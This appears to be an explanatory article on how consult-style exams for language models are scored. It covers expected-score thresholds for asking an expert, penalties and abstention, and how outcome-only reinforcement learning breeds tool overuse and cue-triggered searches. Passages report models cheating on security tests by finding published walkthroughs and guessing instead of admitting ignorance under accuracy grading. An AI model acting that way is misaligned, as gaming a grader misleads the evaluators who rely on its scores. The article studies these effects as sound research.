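# Why scored language models reach for outside help, and how exams that allow consultation are designed and reviewed

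## What a consult exam is and what its score is meant to measure

A graded evaluation of a language model is a test in which software gives the model questions or tasks and converts its responses into a score. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, like those behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run these tests to compare versions of a model, and governments, buyers and researchers use the results to judge what a model can do. Many tests are closed-book, but others let the model search the web, run a calculation or ask someone else before it answers. If points depend only on the final answer, it is worth using any help that carries no penalty and makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the test's writer planned for it.

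Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes Claude, describes the usual parts of such a test. A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A grader is the logic that scores an attempt at the task, and a transcript is the complete record of that attempt, including intermediate steps. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call while answering, such as a search engine, a program that executes code, or another model. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also supplies the prompt, any memory, and the limits on time or the number of calls.

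### One medical question, asked three ways

*Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reprints a question from the public sample of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A healthy 30-year-old woman in a comfortable room moves from standing to lying on her back, and the examinee must choose what happens to the reflex control of her heart and circulation. The eight options combine rises and falls in three quantities: the activity of pressure sensors in the carotid sinus (in the neck), the activity of stretch receptors in the atria of the heart, and vagus nerve signals to the heart.

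In a closed exam, the harness sends the model the question and the options, perhaps with an instruction to end with a single letter. The model may reason at length before answering. It has no search engine and nobody to ask, so any information it uses about posture and blood pressure has to come from its parameters, the numerical values that training has set. The grader then compares the model's letter with the official key.

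In a consult exam, the model gets the same question with a description of one or more tools. It might search for "baroreceptor response standing to supine", read the passages that the harness returns and choose a letter, or it might answer without searching. An expert can also replace the search engine. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on many subjects and let each model either answer alone or ask an expert, whose answer then counted as the model's own. The prompt stated how often the expert was right and how many points the model would lose by asking. With an expert to ask, a model with no usable knowledge of stretch receptors can still answer the posture question correctly.

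Shaikh and colleagues ran the question as a discuss exam. They gave it separately to five copies of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and passed the replies to a facilitator, a program that also called GPT-4. In three replies, the answer was that all three quantities rise, because lying down raises the volume and pressure of blood at the sensors. In the other two, the rise at the carotid sinus was in doubt, on the ground that the body was already keeping the pressure steady. The facilitator summarised the split, sent the group a follow-up question about whether the pressure would stimulate the sensors despite the body's compensation, and then repeated the original question. These rounds continue until all five copies choose the same letter, which becomes the group's answer.

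The five copies of GPT-4 in that discussion had the same parameters and no outside input. Their responses differed only because the model picks its words partly at random, so the discussion gave the group more reasoning but no new facts. Other discuss exams include a different model, a person, or members who can search, and these can add new facts as well.

"Closed exam", "consult exam" and "discuss exam" are working labels, and the table below gives the terms that researchers use. The field's vocabulary is still loose. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, issued a call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that asked in part which terms the field should standardise.

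### The claim that a score supports

An examiner who asks a model the posture question wants to measure something more general, perhaps its knowledge of physiology. This is called the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

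*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, into parts. In GSM8K, for example, the construct (what the benchmark is meant to measure) is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. People then make claims based on the result, but the link from task to claim often goes unexamined. Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed in the paper, only 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to define the construct before they test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

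Adding a search engine to the posture question doesn't change the task or the grader, but the claim about what the score measures has to change.

| Format | Terms in the literature | Claim that a good score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Closed exam | closed-book | The model can answer such questions from its parameters and its own reasoning |
| Consult exam | open-book, tool-augmented, search-enabled; help-seeking, where asking is a choice | The model can answer such questions with these tools and this harness |
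| Discuss exam | multi-agent | This group can answer such questions under this procedure |

*Closed-book* is the most settled of these terms. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, withholds all sources and tools to probe what it calls "parametric knowledge". Even closed-book scores need some care to interpret. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which can make a model fail even when it knows the answer. They also point out that the mathematics contest AIME, written for people without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it would not predict performance with larger numbers.

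A model's score on a consult exam can depend a good deal on the tools and harness it is given. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) put the same 862 hard medical questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, under several conditions. It scored 23.4% without retrieval and 23.7% when the harness fetched medical passages before the model began to reason. It scored 26.3% when retrieval waited until a separate model had read the first attempt and identified a gap in it. A panel of GPT-4o-mini copies in specialist roles, without retrieval, scored 18.1%. The panel's set-up differed from the single model's in more than the discussion, so the lower score can't be attributed to discussion alone. Riccio and colleagues also treat differences of about one point with caution.

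They also tried live web search on 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 36% with no search, 41% with a search at the start, and 47% with a search after the diagnosed gap. The last two scores differ by six questions, which is too few to rely on. The choice of search tool matters more for what the score measures. The tool was itself a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku with web access, so another company's model did some of the work behind GPT-4o-mini's score.

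Help can also change the gap between two models' scores. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares small models of several sizes on the same questions, with and without a passage that contains the answer. Without the passage, the larger models did clearly better, as one would expect if they had memorised more of their training text. Every model improved with the passage, and the results suggest that the smaller ones gained more. The closed-book scores are therefore more useful for comparing how much the models have memorised, while the open-book scores are closer to a measure of how well they read.

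Whether an act counts as cheating also depends on what the exam is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, who searched CAISI's own transcripts in 2025, class it as cheating when a model finds a published walkthrough for a security exercise online, because the exercise was meant to test hacking skill. BrowseComp, a benchmark described in Anthropic's guide, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the open web, so searching is the skill being tested.

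### AI-assisted language tests for people

Exams for people have a similar problem. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) considers English proficiency tests such as TOEFL and IELTS, which candidates take largely without assistance. Universities treat the score as evidence that a candidate can cope with study in English. Gui questions this inference because students now read, translate, draft and revise with AI tools, so the abilities they need may change while the test stays the same. Gui calls this "AI-mediated construct drift". The usual statistical checks can miss it, since raters may still agree with one another and scores may stay reliable even as they become worse predictors of how well candidates will cope at university.

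Gui then compares three rules on AI access by the claim about candidates that each supports. A ban gives clear evidence that a candidate can do certain tasks in English unaided. Unrestricted access looks more like real study, but candidates would bring different tools and skill in using them, so their scores would be hard to interpret without extensive records of what each of them did. The middle option, which Gui calls bounded AI mediation, gives every candidate the same controlled assistant, with fixed limits and a log of every exchange. In a sample writing task, the assistant may explain vocabulary, summarise paragraphs and flag incoherent passages, but it may not write the argument. One AI-generated summary contains two planted errors, which the candidate has to find and correct using the source. Gui claims only that a good score would show that the candidate can write from sources in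 English with bounded help.

Gui raises several of the objections to this proposal. Unaided English still matters, because a student needs enough of it to notice that a translation is implausible. Widening the construct could also be unfair, because universities mostly require these tests of international students, who would then have to prove a skill with AI that native speakers never have to prove. The proposal is also conceptual. Gui presents no new data, and nobody has yet validated a test of this kind.

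Still, the argument applies fairly well to models. If a hospital plans to use a model with a medical search engine, a consult exam with the same search engine measures more of what the hospital needs to know than a closed exam does. Allowing search changes the construct, in this case to a more useful one. If the hospital wants to know how the model performs when the search engine is down, the closed score is the right one. A mismatch between the help allowed and the claim made undermines the score's validity. NIST likewise treats validity as depending on the evaluation's context and the claim, as well as on the instrument.

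### What "incentive" means for a model

We can speak of a model's incentive to consult without assuming that it wants to pass, as a person taking an exam usually does, but it helps to specify which incentive we mean.

In one sense, the word "incentive" describes training. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If attempts with a search end in a correct answer more often than attempts without one, the adjustment makes searching more frequent. This doesn't require the model to want points or even to represent them. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of how training might produce deceptive models, uses "incentive" for this kind of pressure and stresses that identifying the incentives in a training process requires looking closely at its details. An exam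 puts no such pressure on a model if nobody feeds the results back into training.

People can feed test results back into a system without reinforcement learning, by adjusting it until its scores rise. Anthropic's guide warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and gives search as an example. If a team tests only whether its agent searches when it should, needless searches don't lower the score.

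The word can also refer to a scoring rule stated in the prompt. *You lose a tenth of a point for asking the expert* is a reason to ask less often if the model acts on it, and whether it does has to be tested. Alexander and Kling (2026) make this point in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, drawing on survey economics, where a question is "incentive compatible" if its format rewards a truthful answer. That notion presupposes a respondent with something at stake. They conclude that incentive compatibility for language models is an open empirical question and that a designer cannot build it in.

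Early evidence gives little reason to assume that models comply with scoring rules. You et al. included conditions in which a correct answer from the expert scored lower than a wrong answer given alone, so asking could only lose points. All seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, still asked, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines a related choice, whether to answer at all. One of its prompts asks the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below a stated threshold, and gives the credit for abstaining. As the title indicates, abstaining is not the same as following the threshold.

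Developers have an incentive in the everyday sense. Benchmark results help determine which improvements count as progress, as Bean and colleagues note, and a high published score is good for business. This interest need not match the model's behaviour. A company can raise its score without changing the model's parameters, by attaching a better search engine or polling several copies of the model. A model can also consult so often that it lowers its developer's score, as would happen to the seven models under the harshest of You and colleagues' rules.

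## When a scoring rule makes consulting worthwhile

In a scored exam, an examinee will consult outside help whenever it can if four conditions hold: only the final answer earns points, help makes that answer more likely to be correct, consulting carries little or no penalty, and the examinee does whatever has the highest expected score (the average over many questions of the same kind). An examiner who doesn't want that has to make at least one of these conditions false.

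| Premise | A design change that removes it |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer earns points | Mark the route as well, for instance by giving no credit when the transcript shows that the model copied its answer from a web page |
| Help makes a correct answer more likely | Withdraw the tools, or write questions that the available tools can't help with |
| Help costs little or nothing | Deduct points for each request, or cap the number of requests so that each one uses up a scarce allowance |
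| The examinee chooses what scores best | Let the harness decide when to consult, for instance by fetching a passage for every question |

Consulting continues when the choice is taken away from the model, but the model's preference no longer affects how much help it gets. The premise about choice also describes an ideal examinee, and real models can depart from it, as did the seven models tested by You and colleagues.

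### The consultation threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and a request for help costs *c*. The model has a probability *z* of getting this question right by itself. The expert is right with probability *a*, the expert's answer becomes the model's answer, and the fee is due even if the expert is wrong. Answering alone then has an expected score of *z*, and consulting has an expected score of *a* − *c*. Consulting pays when

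*z* < *a* − *c*.

This rule is the baseline in work by You and colleagues, which splits the cost into a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, an expert is right 90% of the time, and the fee is 0.25, consulting has an expected score of 0.65 and answering alone has 0.70. The model should therefore answer alone, even though the expert is much more accurate. If help were free, the model should consult any expert who was even slightly more accurate than itself.

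In the rule, *z* is the model's chance of success on a single question, which can be far from its average. A model that averages 70% might be certain to answer half the questions correctly and have a 40% chance on each of the others. It would earn 0.70 per question by always answering alone, 0.65 by always consulting, and 0.825 by consulting only on the harder half. The expert's accuracy, *a*, also has to be its accuracy on the question being considered. If the expert tends to fail where the model fails, as a copy of the same model might well do, then *a* is lower on the questions where the model needs help.

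Nadeem Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, extends the calculation to a small model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its reasoning. Each further step of reasoning is penalized, so the case for handing over is stronger early on, when it saves more steps. But waiting can also help, because another step may show whether the small model will succeed. Shaikh's analysis implies that if an exam penalizes asking but not reasoning, the ideal examinee works through the question before deciding whether to ask.

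All of this requires the model to have a decent estimate of *z*. Shaikh proves a bound that relates the avoidable loss from a handover policy to how well calibrated that estimate is, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence is the damaging error. If *a* − *c* is 0.65, a model that has a 50% chance of being right but estimates 90% will answer alone and lose 0.15 points on average.

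### Penalties for wrong answers

Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points, whoever supplied it. Answering alone has an expected score of *z* − *L*(1 − *z*), and consulting has one of *a* − *L*(1 − *a*) − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that consulting pays when

(1 + *L*)(*a* − *z*) > *c*.

Turning a wrong answer into a right one used to gain 1 point and now gains 1 + *L*, while the fee stays the same, so penalising errors makes consulting more worthwhile. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 lowers the expected score to 0.40 (0.70 − 0.30) for answering alone and 0.55 (0.90 − 0.10 − 0.25) for consulting, so the model should now consult. Consulting is the better choice at any penalty above 0.25. In general, the model should consult when its own chance of being right, *z*, is below *a* − *c*/(1 + *L*). In the example, this threshold is 0.65 with no penalty, 0.775 with a penalty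 of 1 and 0.875 with a penalty of 9. As the penalty grows, the fee matters less and the threshold approaches the expert's accuracy.

*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) covers the special case in which the expert is always right. An agent predicts what a person wants and either acts on the prediction or takes up the person's time by asking. It should ask when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

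The threshold for answering alone depends on whose mistakes the examiner penalises. In a variant by You and colleagues, only the model's own wrong answers lose points. The threshold then becomes (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*), which is higher than the expert's accuracy. With an 80% expert and a penalty of 1, it is 0.9. A model with an 85% chance of being right would expect 0.70 points from answering alone and 0.80 from asking. It should therefore hand the question to the less accurate expert, even though this lowers the expected share of correct answers.

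### "I don't know" and stated confidence targets

So far the model has had to give either its own answer or the expert's, but it could also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under right-or-wrong grading, each guess still had a higher expected score than declining, since even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting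 uncertainty.

Grading by accuracy can also make the safer of two systems look worse to a developer choosing between them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, reports a test of a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, which would lower its standing on a standard leaderboard. With 1 point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

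The 2025 preprint of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising errors and stating the penalty in each question. The proposed instruction is to answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then has a positive expected score exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the preprint mistakenly prints 2) and 9 for 0.9. Some exams for people have long used similar scoring and stated the penalty in their instructions, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

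So far, stating the target hasn't been enough to make models follow it. In the 2026 case study, four leading models of late 2025 all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* covers 12 versions of small open models. With the target at 0.75, a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

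Training may do better. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace earlier failures partly to a training step that rescales rewards within each batch of attempts at a question, which usually erases the size of the penalty. After they removed that step and limited the largest penalties, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at a target of 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. As Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the scoring rule gives the model a reason to abstain when unsure but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right, so the rule alone can't close such a gap.

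Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use.

### Consulting as a third option

A model that can consult, answer alone or abstain has three expected scores to compare. The table uses the earlier example (a 70% chance of answering correctly alone, an expert who is right 90% of the time, and a fee of 0.25 for consulting) and varies the penalty for a wrong answer.

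| Penalty for an error | Equivalent confidence target | Answer alone | Consult | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | Answer alone |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | Consult |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | Consult |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.00 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |

At a penalty of 3, a model should abstain if it has no expert and ask if it has one. A consult exam can therefore turn abstentions into correct answers, which is a good reason to allow help if the examiner cares about usefulness. Once the penalty passes 6.5, though, the expert's one error in ten loses too many points, and abstaining scores better. Error penalties favour consulting over answering alone at every level, but they favour it over abstaining only when *a* exceeds (*L* + *c*)/(1 + *L*), where *a* is the expert's accuracy, *L* is the error penalty and *c* is the deduction for consulting.

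When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining never scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that this also applies to models with search, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

A designer who combines confidence targets with a consultation fee has to set the fee on the same scale as the scores. In their journal version, Kalai and colleagues state the rule as a credit for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. This gives the same incentives as the penalty when the model chooses between answering and abstaining, because the scores are only rescaled. A fixed fee changes the incentives unless it is rescaled too. At a target of 0.5 and a fee of 0.25 on the credit scale, the model's expected score is 0.70 alone and 0.65 with the expert, so it answers alone. Under the penalty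 version in the table, it consults. To keep the incentives the same, the designer would have to halve the fee on the credit scale.

### Advice that the model may ignore

In these examples, the expert's answer replaces the model's. With a search engine, the model usually reads the results and then decides its own answer, so free advice carries no risk for an ideal examinee.

A model faces a question with two possible answers, A and B, and gives A a 70% chance. An adviser who is right 60% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, recommends one of them. If the model has to adopt the recommendation, its expected score falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If it may ignore the recommendation, it can calculate that B has only a 39% chance even when the adviser recommends it, so it keeps A either way and its expected score stays at 0.70. An adviser who is right 90% of the time is worth following,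 because a recommendation of B raises B's chance to 79%, and the expected score rises to 0.90.

The general result is I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the theorem as a cornerstone of decision theory, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a short proof. After hearing advice, an examinee can still give the answer they would have given without it, so their best answer now has an expected score at least as high. This holds for any advice, so it holds on average. The 2026 paper also observes that a buyer who can inspect information for free will want to inspect more and more of it. By the same reasoning, an ideal examinee with free search has no reason to stop searching unless there is a fee or a limit.

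The freedom to ignore advice is especially valuable when wrong answers carry a large penalty. At a penalty of 9, always following the 90% adviser earns zero on average. A model that weighs the recommendation can answer A when the adviser agrees, which makes it 95% sure, and abstain when the adviser says B, because being 79% sure of B isn't enough to justify answering. That policy earns 0.36 per question. Even after a fee of 0.25, it scores better than abstaining outright, which the model in the table could not do by consulting.

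Decision theorists call the gain from a signal its value of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it as the difference between an ideal agent's expected score with the signal and the best expected score without it. With no error penalty, the 90% adviser adds 0.20 to the expected score and the 60% adviser adds nothing. The ideal agent's expected score is the upper limit for any agent that sees the same signals. A real model can score lower than that, and even lower than it would without help.

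Good's theorem requires that the agent's acts not change how likely the possible states of the world are, which rules out some games against other players, and that its beliefs and plans stay coherent as evidence arrives. The proof also assumes that the agent can still give its original answer after seeing the evidence, which is especially doubtful for a language model. Whatever the model reads becomes part of the text it answers from, and nothing guarantees that it can ignore a useless passage and answer as it would have before.

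An experiment by You and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of this. They gave three models 512 science questions and added to the prompt a small table of the model's measured confidence and the expected score from consulting. The table contained nothing about the science, so an ideal examinee's own answers would have been just as accurate with it. In one setting, the models' accuracy when answering alone fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The experiment tested only information about scores, and search results or an expert's advice might do more or less harm.

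A model can also be misled by advice it understands. The 60% adviser is harmless only to an examinee who knows that the adviser is right 60% of the time. A model that treats the adviser as an authority and follows every recommendation loses 0.10 points per question, even though the exam has no penalty for consulting. Reading also uses time and room for text. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models agents that lose some utility for each piece of evidence they process, and shows that after a certain number of pieces, processing another is expected to lose more than it gains. When a model is short of either time or room, some search results aren't worth opening even if the scoring rule doesn't penalize opening them.

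## How training on correct answers teaches models to call tools

Reinforcement learning can make a language model use tools frequently without first working out whether the help is worth it, a step an ideal examinee would take before asking. Developers commonly train tool-using models with an outcome-only reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls one outcome score spread over the whole attempt "the workhorse".

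### One round of training

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In each round, the model makes several attempts at the same question. By chance, it may call a calculator in some attempts and not in others. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each attempt with a correct final answer and 0 to the rest. To calculate each attempt's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive for a correct attempt and negative for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. These tokens include the request for a tool but not the tool's reply.

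Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets four right. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones include a calculator call, the calls receive 3 − 1 = +2 in total, and the model becomes more likely to use the calculator. In one of those three correct attempts, the model may already have had the right answer and called the calculator only to check it. That call still gets +1, the same as a call the model needed to answer correctly. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in models that run code to crop or enlarge an image, where a block of code earns credit for appearing alongside a correct answer even if it was redundant.

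*TrajEvolve* (2026) gives a longer example from ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent completes a task in ten steps, but the first four are searches of two irrelevant drawers. An outcome-only reward credits all ten steps, even though replaying the attempt with steps removed shows that the agent would have succeeded without the first four.

Training makes tool calls more common when they appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, even if the gain in accuracy is small. If a useless call appears equally often in both, training encourages it about as much as it discourages it, so needless calls don't always become more common.

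When all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. So if a model always gets a question right, an outcome-only reward can't train it to avoid needless calls on that question. The model could learn to call tools on hard questions, where calls help, and keep calling them on easy ones.

### Tool calls on questions that don't need them

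In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in 16 models. They define tool overuse as calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it, or when the call adds no information. Each model first attempted every question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight times without tools. Questions it got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. The model then tried the questions again with the option of using a Python interpreter. The table gives the average accuracy and number of calls per question.

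| Models | Simple: no tool | Simple: with tool | Calls | Complex: no tool | Complex: with tool | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 | 93.20% | 86.40% | 0.53 | 16.42% | 45.97% | 0.58 |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.21% | 89.92% | 1.42 | 18.34% | 29.09% | 1.57 |
| Six general open models | 95.75% | 81.27% | 0.86 | 14.08% | 15.58% | 0.93 |

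The models called the interpreter almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones, and their accuracy on simple questions fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra text from needless calls interferes with the model's reasoning. Two small Llama models account for most of the drop among the open models. The four open Qwen models lost between 1.5 and 5.3 percentage points.

Some of the gap may come from how the questions were sorted. The no-tool scores appear to come from the same eight attempts that decided which questions were simple, so lucky guesses would make those questions look easier than they are. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.2's accuracy over the simple and complex questions together works out to 95.3% without the tool and 91.5% with it. The Claude Haiku 4.5 results need more caution, because 959 of the 1,319 grade-school problems are in its complex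 group, which looks more like a formatting or grading problem than trouble with arithmetic.

To test whether training produces the habit, Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with an outcome-only reward. As training went on, they counted calls on problems from AIME, a much harder contest. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8. To measure reasonable use, they had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times before reinforcement learning and recorded the most calls it made in any correct answer. All three models ended up above their average for this number across the problems.

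They then continued training the 7B and 32B models with a reward that favored fewer calls. In each group of 32 attempts, a correct answer with the fewest calls earned 1 point, and other correct answers lost 0.05 per call, up to 16 calls. A correct answer therefore earned at least 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over three benchmarks, calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model (from 5.1 to 1.7) and by 60.7% for the 32B model (from 2.8 to 1.1). Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose slightly for the 32B model.

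The effect differed between easy and hard problems. On GSM8K, the 7B model went from 2.2 calls to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy, so nearly all of those calls had been unnecessary. On the 2024 AIME, it went from 4.5 calls to 2.3, and its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. Some of the calls it stopped making may have been useful, though the drop in accuracy is only about one problem in 30.

Penalizing tool calls should reduce them whatever their cause, so this result doesn't prove that the original reward caused them. The rise during training is better evidence, but it comes from open models using a Python interpreter for mathematics, and Zeng and colleagues caution that results may differ for search engines and other tools. They tested the frontier models but didn't train them, so the cause of those models' tool-calling habits remains unknown.

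### Do models misjudge what they know?

The rival explanation is that models call tools because they underestimate what they can do alone. Zeng and colleagues favour both explanations, and call this one the "knowledge epistemic illusion". To test it, they had models answer questions from GSM8K and two years of AIME without tools, repeating each question 1,024 times. The share of correct answers to a question is a good estimate of the model's chance of solving it unaided. They grouped the questions by that share and counted the calls the model made when it had the interpreter.

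The number of tool calls showed no consistent trend as the models' unaided accuracy rose. It should have fallen if models called tools when their own knowledge ran short. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, though the exact figure is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the same model 0.56 calls on simple GSM8K questions. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions they got right less than 20% of the time. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most when its unaided accuracy was between 20% and 40%, and began to do harm at about 80%.

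They then trained two models on pairs of answers to the same question, teaching them to prefer the answer with few or no tool calls over the one with many. Calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools, and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B, while accuracy rose by about 3% and 1% respectively. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as the training correcting the models' estimates of their own knowledge. But the pairs directly teach a preference for fewer calls, which would reduce calls even in a model that already judged its knowledge correctly.

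In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task with easy, medium and hard versions. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations just before it replies whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the probe could tell which was which 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Starting the model's reply with a sentence chosen according to the probe's prediction, such as a statement that it could solve the task directly, cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Telling models to use tools sparingly worked much less well, because it often suppressed calls on hard tasks too.

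Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten unaided attempts. Four small open models called a tool when they didn't need one, or failed to call one when they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of the questions and missed a necessary one on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B missed a necessary call on 39.0%. In most of the mistakes made by the two models that Cheng and colleagues traced in detail, a probe of the model's internal activations correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

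A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's choice, so finding it doesn't show that the model "knows" when it needs help. In arithmetic, the probe may be detecting little more than the size of the numbers. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. Still, if models do contain information about when they need help, not knowing their limits can't be the only reason they make bad decisions about tools.

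No experiment here varied both factors, so we can't say how much each contributes. The reward better explains why calls grow during training. It doesn't explain the starting point, since general open models already made 0.86 calls per simple GSM8K question. Calling also made the model less accurate on the simple questions, so a reward for correct answers wouldn't favour it there. Those calls could come from misjudgement, or from a habit learned on harder questions and never corrected on easy ones, which would also fit the probe results.

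### Searches prompted by irrelevant cues

A model can also learn to call a tool in response to a cue unrelated to whether it needs one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. In each training run, they added a cue to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a web index label. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems and measured how much more often the model searched.

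The model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the web-index label and 0.9% of the same problems without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On DeepMath, a harder set, the label raised searches by 19.9 points. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two tags, is common in exam prompts and raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. A model trained without cues hardly reacted to any of them. An examiner who changes only the answer format could therefore change how often a model searches.

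Programming cues had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues added them to the mathematics problems in training, but the model made few extra Python calls when it later saw them on factual questions. It formed the shortcut only for search, and they connect this to how well it had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

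The programming cues might have been weaker than the search cues, so the researchers also swapped them. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. The shortcut seems to need both a well-learned tool and a cue that suggests it, but with only two tools, it is hard to separate skill from other differences between search and Python. The cue also had to be strongly correlated with search questions in training. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-tag cue were search questions, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points, and at 70% it disappeared.

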